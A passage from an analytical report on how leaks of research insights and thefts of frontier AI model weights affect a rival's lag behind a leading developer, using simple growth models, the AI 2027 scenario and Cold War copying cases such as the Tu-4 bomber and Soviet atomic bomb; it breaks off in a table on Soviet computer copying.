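A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but a research insight may exist at the same time in code, in a design document, on a slide for executives and in the memory of everyone who worked on it. Guarding one of these copies doesn't protect the others. Valuable insights can also be small and simple. Someone could have given away the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in an overheard phone call.

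The report lists 44 methods of attack, which 20 experts in AI research and security helped assess. Six of the methods are specific to insights, such as reading a researcher's screen over their shoulder or drawing out information in conversation. The experts worried most about human sources. They also thought that an amateur with $1,000 and a few days could exploit some weaknesses, including exposed passwords and talkative former employees. A newer risk is that an AI assistant with access to all of a company's code may reveal one team's secrets to another.

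Very little information has to leak for a rival to get a developer's research insights. Dean considered one kilobyte a month enough, which is about 170 words of English, compared with 2 terabytes for weights. He assumed that a month's most important findings fit into ten kilobytes, and he counted them as secure only if a thief could not get a tenth of that. He estimated that about 1,000 employees of a leading US company had broad access to such findings and could probably reproduce them from memory. He expected that number to reach about 2,000 in 2026, with up to 1% of them, or 20 people, passing secrets to China. All these numbers are judgments from April 2025.

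Stolen weights are useful as soon as the rival can run them, whereas an insight can improve every model the rival builds from then on. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. A rival that learned the method before its publication would not have gained a model it could use right away, but it could have improved each of its later models. Such an advantage can last from weeks to years, depending on when others make the same discovery or find something better.

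### The resting gap

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan divides the rival's progress into two parts. The rival's own research adds a fixed amount of ability, *a*, each month. Leaks add a fixed share, δ, of the capability gap, *G*, because a rival that is far behind has more to learn from the leader than one that has almost caught up. This share is the leak rate. If the leader gains ν a month, the gap changes at the rate

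$$\frac{dG}{dt} = \nu - a - \delta G$$

When the gap is wide, the rival learns a lot from leaks and the gap shrinks. When the gap is narrow, the rival has little left to learn and the leader pulls away. In between is the resting gap, *G*\*, where both sides advance equally fast. Setting the rate of change to zero gives

$$G^* = \frac{\nu - a}{\delta}$$

The path towards it comes from the same equation. Since ν − *a* equals δ*G*\*, the gap changes at the rate −δ(*G* − *G*\*). The distance from the resting gap therefore shrinks in proportion to its size, and a gap that starts at *G*<sub>0</sub> follows

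$$G(t) = G^* + (G_0 - G^*)\,e^{-\delta t}$$

Half of the remaining distance disappears every 0.69/δ months. As with continuous copying, where the rival started makes no difference in the end. (If the leader is slower than the rival's own research, the resting gap is negative and the rival eventually overtakes it.)

### Estimating the leak rate

Nobody has measured δ. Gan infers it from two estimates in the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an August 2026 essay by the group behind *AI 2027*. The essay estimates that the US leads China by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if US developers stopped.

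At a constant speed, a rival six months behind would catch up in six months. If it would take twelve months instead, the rival must slow down on the way, as it would if it depended on leaks and had less and less to learn. The longer the catch-up time is compared with the lag, the more the rival must have depended on leaks.

To make this exact, let *u* be the ratio of leaked progress to own research at the moment the leader stops, so *u* = δ*G*<sub>0</sub>/*a*. With ν at zero, the gap closes after ln(1 + *u*)/δ months. If the rival was keeping pace until then, its lag was *G*<sub>0</sub>/(*a* + δ*G*<sub>0</sub>). Dividing the first by the second gives

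$$\frac{\text{catch-up time}}{\text{lag}} = \frac{(1+u)\ln(1+u)}{u}$$

For a ratio of two, *u* is about 3.9. Leaks then supply about 80% of the rival's progress, and its own research runs at about a fifth of the leader's pace. The leak rate is ln(4.9)/12, or about 0.13, so leaks close roughly 13% of the gap each month. Gan also fits a version in which AI speeds up research, and the leak rate in that version is somewhat lower.

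If progress is again measured in months of the leader's work, ν is 1, *a* is about 0.2, and the gap numerically equals the lag. The resting lag is then six months, which follows from the calculation's assumption that the rival was keeping pace.

A leak rate of 0.13 means a piece of the leader's progress takes 7.5 months on average to reach the rival. A rival with no research of its own would therefore settle at a lag of 7.5 months, just as a continuous copier with no research settles near its copying delay. This rival makes a fifth of its progress through its own research, which reduces the lag to six months.

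The answer changes a lot within the essay's own range for the lead. The table keeps the catch-up time at twelve months.

| Lag | Leak rate per month | Own research, as a share of the leader's pace | Time to close half the distance to the resting gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24% | 6% | 2.9 months |
| 6 months | 13% | 20% | 5.2 months |
| 8 months | 7% | 42% | 9.5 months |

The catch-up time matters just as much. If China needed eight months instead of twelve to close a six-month lag, leaks would account for only about 45% of its progress.

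### More leaks, fewer leaks and none

Suppose the six-month rival's circumstances change on a particular day. The changes below are invented, and the results follow from the formula.

| Change | Resting lag | Lag one year later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 months | 6 months |
| Leak rate doubles | 3 months | 3.1 months |
| Leak rate halves | 12 months | 9.3 months |
| Rival doubles its own research | 4.5 months | 4.8 months |
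| Leaks stop completely | None, the lag keeps growing | 15.6 months |

This rival gains more from doubling the leak rate than from doubling its own research, because its own research starts from such a low level. Without leaks, the constant-speed model applies again with a relative pace, *r*, of 0.2, so the lag grows by 0.8 months every month indefinitely.

Better security widens a leader's lead gradually. Halving the leak rate would eventually add six months to the lead, but only a little over half of that would come in the first year. The lead grows slowly because a wider gap gives the rival more to learn, which partly makes up for the lower leak rate.

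### A single theft fades when insights leak

In the model without leaks, a single theft brought the rival permanently closer to the leader than it would otherwise have been, but with a steady leak of insights that gain is not permanent. Suppose the rival is at its resting lag of six months when it steals a brand-new model and has it running the same day, which cuts the lag to zero. The table compares this rival with one that does the same research of its own but learns nothing from leaks. The saving is how much shorter the lag is than it would have been without the theft.

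| Months after the theft | Lag without leaks | Saving without leaks | Lag with leaks | Saving with leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 | 4.0 | 6 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 9.6 | 6 | 4.8 | 1.2 |
| 24 | 19.1 | 6 | 5.8 | 0.2 |

With leaks, half of the six-month lag is back after about five months, and after two years the theft has made almost no difference.

The reason is that the theft gives the thief progress that leaks would have brought later. A rival six months behind gains 0.8 months of progress from leaks every month, but one that has just caught up gains nothing from them at first, because the leader knows nothing that it doesn't. A rival that never stole anything therefore gains on the thief, quickly at first and then more slowly, until leaks have brought it the same six months of progress that the thief got in one day. In the model without leaks, a rival could get that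 progress only by stealing it, so the thief kept its advantage.

Repeated copying keeps this rival closer to the leader than copying once. If it makes a new copy every three months, and each copy cuts its lag to three months, the lag stays between three and four months for as long as the copying continues. With leaks alone, the lag would be six months.

The way the saving fades in the table depends on treating ability as a single number. A rival that catches up by stealing weights still doesn't know how the leader made them, so it could still learn from leaked methods. If its engineers can build on the copied model, those methods should keep helping them, and the saving should fade more slowly than in the table. If they can't, the saving disappears after six months, when the copy is no better than the rival's own models. The table's figures lie between these two cases.

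### What counts as a leak

The leak rate covers everything the rival learns from the leader, much of it legally. The AI Futures Project mentions distillation and the use of algorithms discovered in the United States, many of which Chinese developers can read in published papers. The rate also includes what the rival learns through hiring. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) noted in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that leading developers had become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described the design and training data of GPT-2 in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about GPT-4 in 2023. According to the paper, improvements by then spread mainly through employees who changed companies.

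Even perfect protection against spies would leave the leak rate well above zero, because insights also leak through papers, job changes and distillation. The no-leaks row in the earlier table shows the case where all of these channels are closed too, so it is useful as an extreme case but is a poor forecast of what tighter security would achieve.

There is little evidence for the law. The lag between the best US and Chinese models has shown no clear long-run growth since 2023, which fits the law's prediction for a rival at its resting gap, but a rival that simply did research as fast as the leader would produce the same pattern. The projection by scaling01 that China will need eleven months to reach Mythos Preview's level doesn't support the twelve-month figure either, because it extends the recent Chinese trend in a straight line and so cannot show whether progress would slow as the gap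 closed.

A better test is whether a rival's progress slows after it suddenly gets closer, as the law predicts. China's relative pace is 0.85 when measured from DeepSeek-R1 and 1.1 when measured from the weaker V3, which fits the law. But almost any uneven series looks slower when measured from just after a jump.

The assumption of one fixed rate is also doubtful, because some insights spread much faster than others. The idea of reasoning models became public when OpenAI released its first one, but many engineering details are invisible from outside. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much progress came from techniques shared across the field and how much from techniques particular to one company, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Over that period, the computing power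 that major developers needed to reach a modest score on a knowledge test fell about fiftyfold, and the two kinds of technique contributed about equally. They concluded that technology may spread more slowly than people often assume.

### Why chips limit what a leak is worth

A rival needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use an insight. Gan's law has no separate terms for them, so under the law a high enough leak rate would shrink the gap to almost nothing. Pilz and colleagues explain why that is unlikely as long as the leader has more computing power.

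A better algorithm lets developers train a model of a given ability for less money. Better algorithms and chips together cut the cost of training an image classifier to 93% accuracy from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Smaller companies can then build models that once only rich companies could afford, but a rich company can use the same algorithm with its larger supply of chips to train a more capable model.

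A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that better algorithms triple what developers get from their computing power each year, while the computing power used to train frontier models grows fivefold. Together, these increase effective training compute fifteenfold a year. Suppose a rival learned every insight immediately but had only a quarter of the leader's training compute (an invented figure). Its lag would be the time the leader takes to quadruple its effective compute, which is about six months at this rate.

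A shortage of chips alone could therefore explain a six-month lag, even if insights leaked instantly. The lag probably comes from both a chip shortage and slow leaks, in which case doubling the leak rate would shorten it by less than the earlier result suggests. If each cause accounted for three months, doubling the leak rate would reduce the lag to four and a half months instead of three.

Measurements of past progress support the emphasis on chips. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Their data leave out reasoning models, though, and rely on outside estimates of the compute used to train the largest closed models.

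An insight may also be less useful to a developer with fewer chips. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained transformers and an older type of model, the LSTM, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The transformer's advantage grew with scale, so a large developer would have gained more from its discovery than a small one. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, about a hundred-thousandth as many as Kimi K3, so applying the result to frontier models requires a lot of extrapolation.

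This pattern may partly reflect what developers were looking for. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that they found methods suited to very large training runs because their runs kept growing, and that a developer with a fixed supply of chips might find methods suited to smaller runs. For example, DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models competed with leading US models on several benchmarks after using about a tenth of the training compute. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues credit this partly to better algorithms. Distillation probably also helped.

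*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) argues that developers with little computing power will still catch up in the long run, as long as the field keeps sharing some of its progress. Secrecy would delay them. Pilz and colleagues expect smaller developers to catch up mainly on tasks where further improvement stops being useful. Reading handwritten digits reached that point in the early 2000s, when programs passed 99% accuracy, and extra chips have given the leader almost no advantage on that task since.

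## When AI does the research: how stolen models and insights compound

In the models so far, a rival's research pace does not depend on how good its AI is. Once AI systems do much of the research, the pace does depend on it, so a stolen model both moves the rival forward and speeds up its later research.

### How much AI speeds up research today

The research multiplier is how many times faster algorithmic progress is with AI help than with humans alone. At a multiplier of 1.5, a developer makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. *AI 2027* defines the multiplier to include the time that experiments take to run, so it is usually well below the speed-up in writing code.

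METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, infer that AI alone has sped up Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times. Applying the same 80% share to METR's whole range gives a speedup of about 1.2 to 2.5 times.

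These figures cover all progress, including progress from more computing power. *AI 2027* attributes about half of ordinary progress to better algorithms and half to more compute. If total progress is 1.7 times as fast as before and AI has not sped up the supply of chips, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times as fast. A research multiplier of 2.4 is therefore a reasonable guess for a leading developer today, though it rests on two judgments and a rough conversion.

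Estimates for coding alone disagree more. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, collected several in August.

| Estimate | What it covers | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| METR study | Coding | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| Anthropic staff, September 2025 (median of heavy users) | Coding | 1.25 |
| Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher | All research labour | 1.7 |
| Kokotajlo's own median | Coding | 2 |
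| Anthropic staff, April 2026 (geometric mean) | Coding | 4 |

METR thought its own figures were too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to join the study. Anthropic's employees probably overestimate the benefit. But their bias could explain the whole rise from 1.25 to 4 only if it had grown enormously in seven months.

Faster coding speeds up research by a smaller factor, because researchers also do other work. Suppose coding takes up half of a researcher's eight-hour day (an invented share) and AI makes it four times as fast. The same work then takes five hours, a speed-up of 1.6. Even if coding took no time, the speed-up would be only 2. To go further, AI also has to take over other work, such as deciding which experiments are worth running, which researchers call research taste. In preliminary results from P-Zero Research, mentioned in the August update,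 Claude Opus 5 matched human experts' research taste on tasks whose answers a computer can check.

### What a month of lag is worth

A higher multiplier means the leader gets more done in each month of its lead. The table shows how much progress separates the leader from a rival that stays exactly two months behind.

| Research multiplier | Algorithmic progress in two months, at human pace | All progress in two months, at the ordinary pace |
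|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 2 months |
| 2.4 | 5 months | 3 months |
| 10 | 20 months | 11 months |
| 25 | 50 months | 26 months |
| 250 | 42 years | 21 years |

The last column is lower because it assumes that half of ordinary progress comes from compute, which keeps growing at its usual speed. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* assigns the multiplier of 25 to an AI that surpasses humans at every part of AI research and 250 to one that is vastly better than the best human researcher. Both multipliers are guesses about systems that did not exist when the forecast appeared.

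A continuous copier with a two-month copying delay would stay two months behind at any of these multipliers. But at a multiplier of 25, it would be missing more than four years of algorithmic progress at human pace. Cutting the delay by a week would reduce that gap by about half a year.

### A single theft when research accelerates

A better model does better research, which produces a still better model. A rival that steals the leader's model can start this loop from the same point. In the scenario *AI 2027*, for example, the leader's model has sped up the leader's research by 50% by early 2026, and stealing that model would speed up Chinese research by nearly as much.

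Suppose the leader finishes a model in month 0, and the rival starts copying it the same day and has the copy working *d* months later. The leader takes τ months to get from that model to some later level of ability, such as an AI that outperforms the best human experts. Both sides may speed up a great deal on the way. The calculation assumes only that, at any given level of ability, the rival moves at *r* times the speed the leader had at that level.

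Every step then takes the rival 1/*r* times as long as it took the leader, so the whole stretch takes τ/*r* months. The rival arrives in month *d* + τ/*r* and the leader in month τ. The rival's lag when it arrives is the difference:

$$L = d + \frac{\tau}{r} - \tau = d + \tau\left(\frac{1}{r}-1\right)$$

If the rival starts copying *A* months after the leader finishes the model, the lag is *A* months longer.

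The relative pace, *r*, here compares the two sides at the same level of ability instead of on the same date. On any given date, the rival's pace is less than *r* times the leader's, because the rival is working with weaker models. If the leader's pace doubles every six months, a rival with *r* = 0.71 that is six months behind moves at 0.35 times the leader's current pace.

When both sides have equally good models, *r* depends largely on chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* assumes square-root returns, so a developer needs four times the research compute to double its pace. A rival with half the leader's compute has an *r* of √0.5, or 0.71, and one with a quarter has an *r* of 0.5. The table shows the lag in months for a two-month copying delay.

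| Leader's time from the stolen model to the later level (τ) | Half the leader's compute | A quarter | A tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9.5 | 20 | 41 |
| 12 months | 7.0 | 14 | 28 |
| 6 months | 4.5 | 8 | 15 |
| 3 months | 3.2 | 5 | 8.5 |

At constant speeds, this formula gives the same lags as the earlier one for a single theft. Acceleration, however, shortens τ for the same rise in ability, so a late theft leaves the leader little time to rebuild its lead. If a rival with half the compute steals a model three months before the leader reaches the later level, the rival reaches that level only 3.2 months after the leader.

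That still leaves the rival behind, though. The copy starts working in month 2 and the leader reaches the later level in month 3, so by then the rival has had only one month to build on the copy. The rival reaches that level 3.2 months after the leader, and whether that delay matters depends on what the leader can do with its better system before then.

The theft brings forward everything the rival does later by the same number of months, just as it does when speeds are constant. A rival that is seven months behind, has half the leader's compute and needs two months for the copy gains 7.9 months. In that time, a developer with a research multiplier of 10 makes as much algorithmic progress as humans alone would make in more than six years.

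### Why growing compute limits the lag

The formula leaves out growth in compute, so it understates how fast the rival would progress. The rival reaches each level later than the leader did and would have more chips by then.

Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. With square-root returns, this doubles each side's capacity for research every year. The leader's total research effort over τ months is then proportional to 2<sup>τ/12</sup> − 1. The rival has to put in the same total effort, but it starts in month *d* and has only *r* times the leader's capacity on any date. Solving for its arrival time gives

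$$L = 12\log_2\!\left(2^{d/12}+\frac{2^{\tau/12}-1}{r}\right)-\tau$$

For a rival with half the leader's compute and a two-month copying delay, this matters a lot for early thefts but only a little for late ones.

| τ | Lag with fixed compute | Lag with growing compute |
|---|---|---|
| 18 months | 9.5 months | 4.7 months |
| 12 months | 7.0 months | 4.1 months |
| 6 months | 4.5 months | 3.3 months |
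| 3 months | 3.2 months | 2.7 months |

If compute doubles every six months, this rival never falls more than six months behind, however long the race lasts. It has half the leader's compute, which is as much as the leader had six months ago, so it can do now what the leader could do then. With a quarter of the leader's compute, it would never fall more than twelve months behind.

The limit holds only if the rival's compute grows as fast as the leader's. If export controls slowed that growth, the lag would keep rising, so the growth rate of the rival's chip supply matters at least as much as its size at the time of the theft.

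### How stolen insights compound

A stolen insight improves the rival's next model, and that model then finds further insights faster. How strongly this compounds depends on how much a model's ability affects research speed. Gan uses a scale of ability from 0, where coding is fully automated, to 1, where an AI surpasses top human experts, and assumes that research on a given amount of compute becomes ten times as fast between the two. An insight that moves the rival a tenth of the way up the scale then speeds up its research by 26%, since 10<sup>0.1</sup> is 1.26.

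The same insight saves more time if it arrives early. For a rival that relies on its own research and has a fixed amount of compute, getting the insight at the start would shorten the whole period by 23%, compared with only 7% at the halfway point. Early on, the insight replaces work that the rival would have had to do with weaker and slower models.

The leader's acceleration also gives the rival more to learn. A faster leader widens the gap, so more progress leaks even at a fixed leak rate. The rival then speeds up somewhat too, without having the leader's chips.

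When people carry the secrets, the leak rate may fall as research speeds up. If research ran ten times as fast and the findings grew in proportion, the kilobyte a month that Dean considered enough would convey only a hundredth of the most important findings instead of a tenth. A spy may also stop understanding the work. In *AI 2027*, most of the leader's human staff can no longer contribute usefully by June 2027, and the best of them keep finding that the AIs tested their ideas weeks earlier. A rival that stole the leader's code and experiment logs would have less trouble, because its own AI systems could read them.

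### What slows the loop down

Automated researchers still need chips to run experiments. When coding becomes fully automated in *AI 2027*, the leader runs 200,000 copies of its model. They do the work of 50,000 of the best human programmers, each sped up 30 times. Yet algorithmic progress is only four times as fast as with humans alone, partly because the copies spend much of their time waiting for experiments.

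This bottleneck hurts the rival more than the leader. By June, the fictional leader uses 6% of its compute to run 250,000 automated researchers and 25% for experiments. A rival with half as much compute could run the same number of researchers on 12% of its compute. But if it also spent 25% on experiments, it could run only half as many experiments as the leader, so a stolen model would end its shortage of researchers but not of experiments.

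Forecasters try to account for such limits. According to the *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model Dec 2025 Update* (2025), two well-known models split AI research into many tasks and estimate what share AI can do at each level of ability. They combine this share with the compute available for experiments and for running the AIs. In both models, each further improvement takes more effort than the last. In August, Lifland and colleagues added to their own model the training a developer must do before it can use a new insight. This lowered their estimated chance of a very fast takeoff (the rise from automated coding to AI that surpasses human experts).

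Algorithms may also approach hard limits. *AI 2027* gives an example in which human researchers would halve the cost of training a certain model every year until they ran out of improvements after five to ten years. If AI made progress 100 times faster, the cost would halve every 3.65 days, and the improvements would run out after 18 to 37 days. A rival two months behind would still be using much worse algorithms when the leader reached the limit, but it would catch up two months later. If researchers repeatedly reached such limits and then found new approaches, the gap would repeatedly shrink and reopen.

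Automation could also reduce leaks, because a company would need fewer people who know its secrets. Dean expected the number of employees with broad access at the leading US company to fall from about 2,000 in 2026 to 200 during 2027 and about 100 by the end of that year. He still thought it likely that at least one of the 200 would be a spy or under coercion. If up to 1% were compromised, as he estimated, that would be up to two of the 200 and one of the 100.

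Cutting employees' access early would slow the leader's research. Even in June 2027 of the scenario, removing all the humans would cut its pace by half. Hundreds of thousands of AI copies would also still have access to the secrets, so an attacker who could no longer recruit an employee might try to trick or take over a copy instead.

### The AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, combines a theft, leaks and automated research in a single story about fictional companies. Its authors considered it plausible that events after 2026 would run up to about five times faster or slower. All the dates and multipliers below are forecasts.

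| Date in the scenario | US leader | Leader's research multiplier | China's leading developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Uses Agent-1 for its own research | 1.5 | Behind, with weaker models and fewer chips |
| Mid-2026 | Keeps improving Agent-1 | – | About six months behind |
| January 2027 | Has Agent-2, which it keeps in-house | 3 | – |
| February 2027 | Loses a copy of Agent-2's weights | – | Steals Agent-2 |
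| March 2027 | Builds Agent-3 and fully automates coding | 4 | Working to run Agent-2 efficiently |
| June 2027 | Relies on AIs for most research | 10 | – |
| August 2027 | Has mostly automated its research | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Has Agent-4, better than any human at AI research | 50 | – |

The attackers steal the whole model in under two hours. They use an insider's credentials to control about 25 servers, each of which sends out roughly 4% of the model. A monitoring system detects the unusual traffic and the US government retaliates with cyberattacks, but China has already isolated its main data centres and suffers no serious damage.

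The August figures are consistent, since China's multiplier of 10 is what the leader had exactly two months earlier, in June. The leader's multiplier rose from 10 to 25 by August. If it rose at a steady percentage rate, the leader made about 33 months of human-pace algorithmic progress in those two months. The figure of 50 months would apply only if the multiplier had been 25 the whole time.

But the two-month lag looks short for a single theft. The leader needed about four months to get from the stolen version of Agent-2 to its June level. In August the leader had 20% of the world's AI compute and the Chinese developer had 10%, so the square-root rule gives *r* = 0.71. With a copying delay of two months, the fixed-compute formula predicts a lag of 3.7 months. For a two-month lag, the Chinese developer would have had to get the copy working in about ten days.

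The remaining spy, who passes on the design of Agent-3 and plans for Agent-4, could explain the difference. The scenario is therefore better evidence of what its authors thought a theft and a spy could achieve together than of what the stolen weights could achieve alone. US companies that steal nothing do worse than China, releasing systems in July that approach the one the leader had in January.

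By August the Chinese developer has lost that spy and must train its own models. It also faces new chip restrictions, and in the scenario the gap is expected to widen again.

### Gan's accelerating calibration

The scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* begins when automated coding does and includes no theft. The leader takes 18 months to get from there to an AI that surpasses top human experts. Better models and more compute speed up its progress, which is about 28 times as fast at the end as at the start. The leader needs about 15 months for the first half of the scale and three for the second, which is why 18 and 3 are useful values of τ in the formula.

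The rival's six-month starting lag and twelve-month catch-up time are the same as in the earlier estimate of the leak rate. Like the 18 months, they come from the AI Futures Project. To match them, leaks have to close 10.6% of the capability gap each month and supply 81% of the rival's initial progress.

Measuring the rival's lag in months can mislead. In these equations, by the time the leader reaches the top of the scale, the lag has fallen from six months to about five, but the capability gap is eleven times as wide as at the start. The table adds a hypothetical theft to the equations. In each case, the rival starts copying the leader's newest system on the date shown and has it working two months later.

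| When the rival starts copying | Lag when the leader reaches the top | Capability gap, as a share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.9 months | 65% |
| Month 0 | 4.7 months | 64% |
| Month 15 | 2.5 months | 46% |

The early theft has almost no effect by the end, as is also the case when speeds are constant and insights leak. The late theft roughly halves the lag, but the rival has still covered only a little over half of the scale when the leader finishes.

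The results depend heavily on the inferred leak rate. In this calibration, the rival's own research runs at 13% of the leader's pace at the same level of ability and on the same date. That is the pace expected of a rival with 1.7% of the leader's research compute. China has far more than that, even if it spreads its chips over several companies. The calibration therefore probably understates the pace of China's own research, unless something other than chips holds it back.

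In the paper's variations, a rival with half the leader's compute and no leaks could also keep pace from six months behind, but would need only six months to catch up if the leader stopped. With equal compute, it would need 4.4 months. In the main calibration, halving the leak rate adds 2.9 months to the catch-up time, while cutting the rival's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5.

Growing compute also shortens the time the rival needs to catch up, even if the capability gap stays the same. If both sides stopped improving their models for two years but kept buying chips, that time would fall from 12 to 5.7 months.

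### How the forecasts have changed

Forecasts of automated research have moved back and forth since April 2025. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. By July, new data had raised their estimate to about 75%. At that pace, coding would be fully automated in mid-2027 instead of March 2027.

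According to the August update, the scenario was partly right about China in mid-2026. Its six-month Chinese lag was close to the measured seven months, and its 12% Chinese share of the world's AI compute still seemed reasonable. But China had apparently not merged its AI companies into a national effort, which the scenario had expected, and US companies had not reached the level of security that the scenario gave the leader.

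Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). A simple extrapolation gives a similar date. It starts from a coding speed-up of 2 in August 2026, which is a gain of 1 over working without AI, and assumes that the gain doubles every five months. The speed-up would then reach 20, Kokotajlo's estimate of what full automation requires, after about 21 months, in May 2028.

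The forecasts then moved earlier because of METR's estimate for Anthropic. In November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that the speedup in progress from AI was about five months ahead of the scenario's schedule. They all now expected an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, the same year as in the scenario, if nobody deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given such an AI only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

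The forecast dates changed a lot in three months, mostly because of one organisation's judgment about one company, which is a reason to treat the new dates cautiously. The forecasters also say that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors. METR's own *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave a much later date in February, though it used deliberately conservative assumptions and came out before METR's estimate for Anthropic.

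Estimates of how long the takeoff will last vary even more. The AI Futures Project's forecasters give medians of 9 to 18 months for the period that Gan models, but their 90th-percentile estimates range from 3.6 to 15.5 years. Suppose a rival with half the leader's compute steals the leader's model at the start, and both sides' compute keeps doubling every six months. With a two-month copying delay and no leaks, the rival would end a nine-month takeoff 3.7 months behind and a 15.5-year takeoff just under six months behind. The length of the takeoff would change the lag by little more than two months, but it would greatly change how much the leader could achieve in each month of that lag.

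## What Cold War copying of machines and industrial secrets shows

Nobody has publicly documented a country stealing a frontier model's weights, so the lag models have not been tested directly. The Cold War allows an indirect test, because historians and economists have worked out much of what happened after the Soviet Union and its allies copied a bomber, an atomic bomb, computers and chips. The bomber and the atomic bomb resemble single thefts, while the copying of computers and chips resembles continuous copying because it went on for decades.

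### A bomber copied part by part

In July 1944 a damaged American B-29, the most advanced bomber of its day, landed at Vladivostok after a raid on Manchuria. Three more soon came down in Soviet territory, and the Soviet Union kept all four (Walter Boyne, *Carbon Copy Bomber*, Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009).

The B-29 had flown its first combat mission less than two months before that landing, but Stalin did not order a copy until June 1945. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and by 1950 the Soviet air force had deployed more than 270 of them. In the single-theft model's terms, the model age at theft, *A*, was about a year. The copying delay, *d*, was about two years to a first flight and up to five years to a large force.

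Soviet engineers took one B-29 apart, measured and photographed every piece, and kept a second aircraft for reference. Hundreds of factories had to learn to make the pieces. Soviet mills could not roll aluminium sheet to American thicknesses, so for each part the engineers had to work out whether a slightly thicker or thinner sheet would do. They also had to analyse unfamiliar plastics, fabrics and lubricants. The analogue computers that aimed the guns by remote control contained parts that no Soviet factory had made. The engine was less of a problem, because the Soviet aircraft industry had built American Wright engines under licence for years and had a suitable engine of its own.

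This work modernised the Soviet aircraft industry, which Boyne considers far more important than the Tu-4's service. The later work of its designer, Andrei Tupolev, supports this view. The Tu-4 first flew four years and eight months after the B-29. Tupolev's own jet bomber, the Tu-16, first flew in April 1952, four years and four months after Boeing's B-47. So the American lead did not widen again, which in the formula means a relative pace, *r*, of about 1. One pair of aircraft is weak evidence, though, and Soviet designers could also learn from captured German research and British jet engines.

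### A bomb design that had to wait for uranium

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American atomic bomb programme, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki in August 1945. Soviet scientists tested a near copy on 29 August 1949, with a force of about 22 kilotons, according to Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*.

The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb took four years, even though its builders had much of the design at the start. Igor Kurchatov, who led the scientific work, followed the American route, so the programme had to build reactors to make plutonium and find uranium to fuel them. According to a New York Review of Books review of David Holloway's history of the programme, the Soviet Union obtained uranium from East Germany and Czechoslovakia and used prisoners to mine new deposits in Central Asia.

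The stolen design therefore saved less time than one might expect. MiGFlug's *The Spy Who Gave Stalin the Bomb*, a popular account, says historians generally agree that it saved one to two years. If that is right, the Soviet Union would have been five or six years behind without its spies. Weapons and Warfare, a military history site, argues that the real secret was whether an atomic bomb could work. The United States revealed that by exploding one, much as OpenAI revealed that reasoning models could work by releasing its first ones.

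MiGFlug also reports that Kurchatov's scientists had a lighter design of their own in 1949. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief in charge of the programme, insisted on the American design because it had already worked. In 1951 the scientists tested an improved bomb that had nearly twice the force and, according to Weapons and Warfare, half the weight.

The American lead didn't grow back with the hydrogen bomb either. The United States tested its first two-stage hydrogen bomb in November 1952 and the Soviet Union tested its own in November 1955, a gap of three years, compared with four for the atomic bomb. Spies may have helped with that too. But the simplest explanation for both the bomb and the bomber is that Stalin gave the work priority for the country's money, factories and scientists. A rival's pace before a theft can therefore be a poor guide to its pace afterwards if its government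 decides the technology is vital.

### Computers: an early lag that copying did not close

The copying of Western electronics was much more systematic. A commission just below the Politburo drew up "shopping lists" of Western technology, and at least six organisations sought the items, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Secrets Moved East*.

*Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) dates the Soviet Union's first stored-program electronic computer to 1951, two years after the first British one and a year after the first American ones. But by the mid-1960s the American lead was overwhelming. Soviet leaders had seen little use for computers beyond scientific calculation, so factories built few and customers asked for few improvements.

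The Soviet bloc then decided to copy the IBM System/360, a family of computers that could share programs, and called its version Ryad. The date of the decision is uncertain. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, recalled that a senior Soviet official had leaked it about ten years earlier, while the official history put it in December 1969. This makes it hard to separate the lag caused by waiting to start (*A*) from the lag caused by the copying itself (*d*), though their sum is clearer. The dates below come from the CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), and the last two rows contain forecasts.

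| What the bloc copied | IBM or Western date | Soviet-bloc date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM 360 family | First produced 1964–65 | Prototypes tested 1971 | 6 to 7 years |
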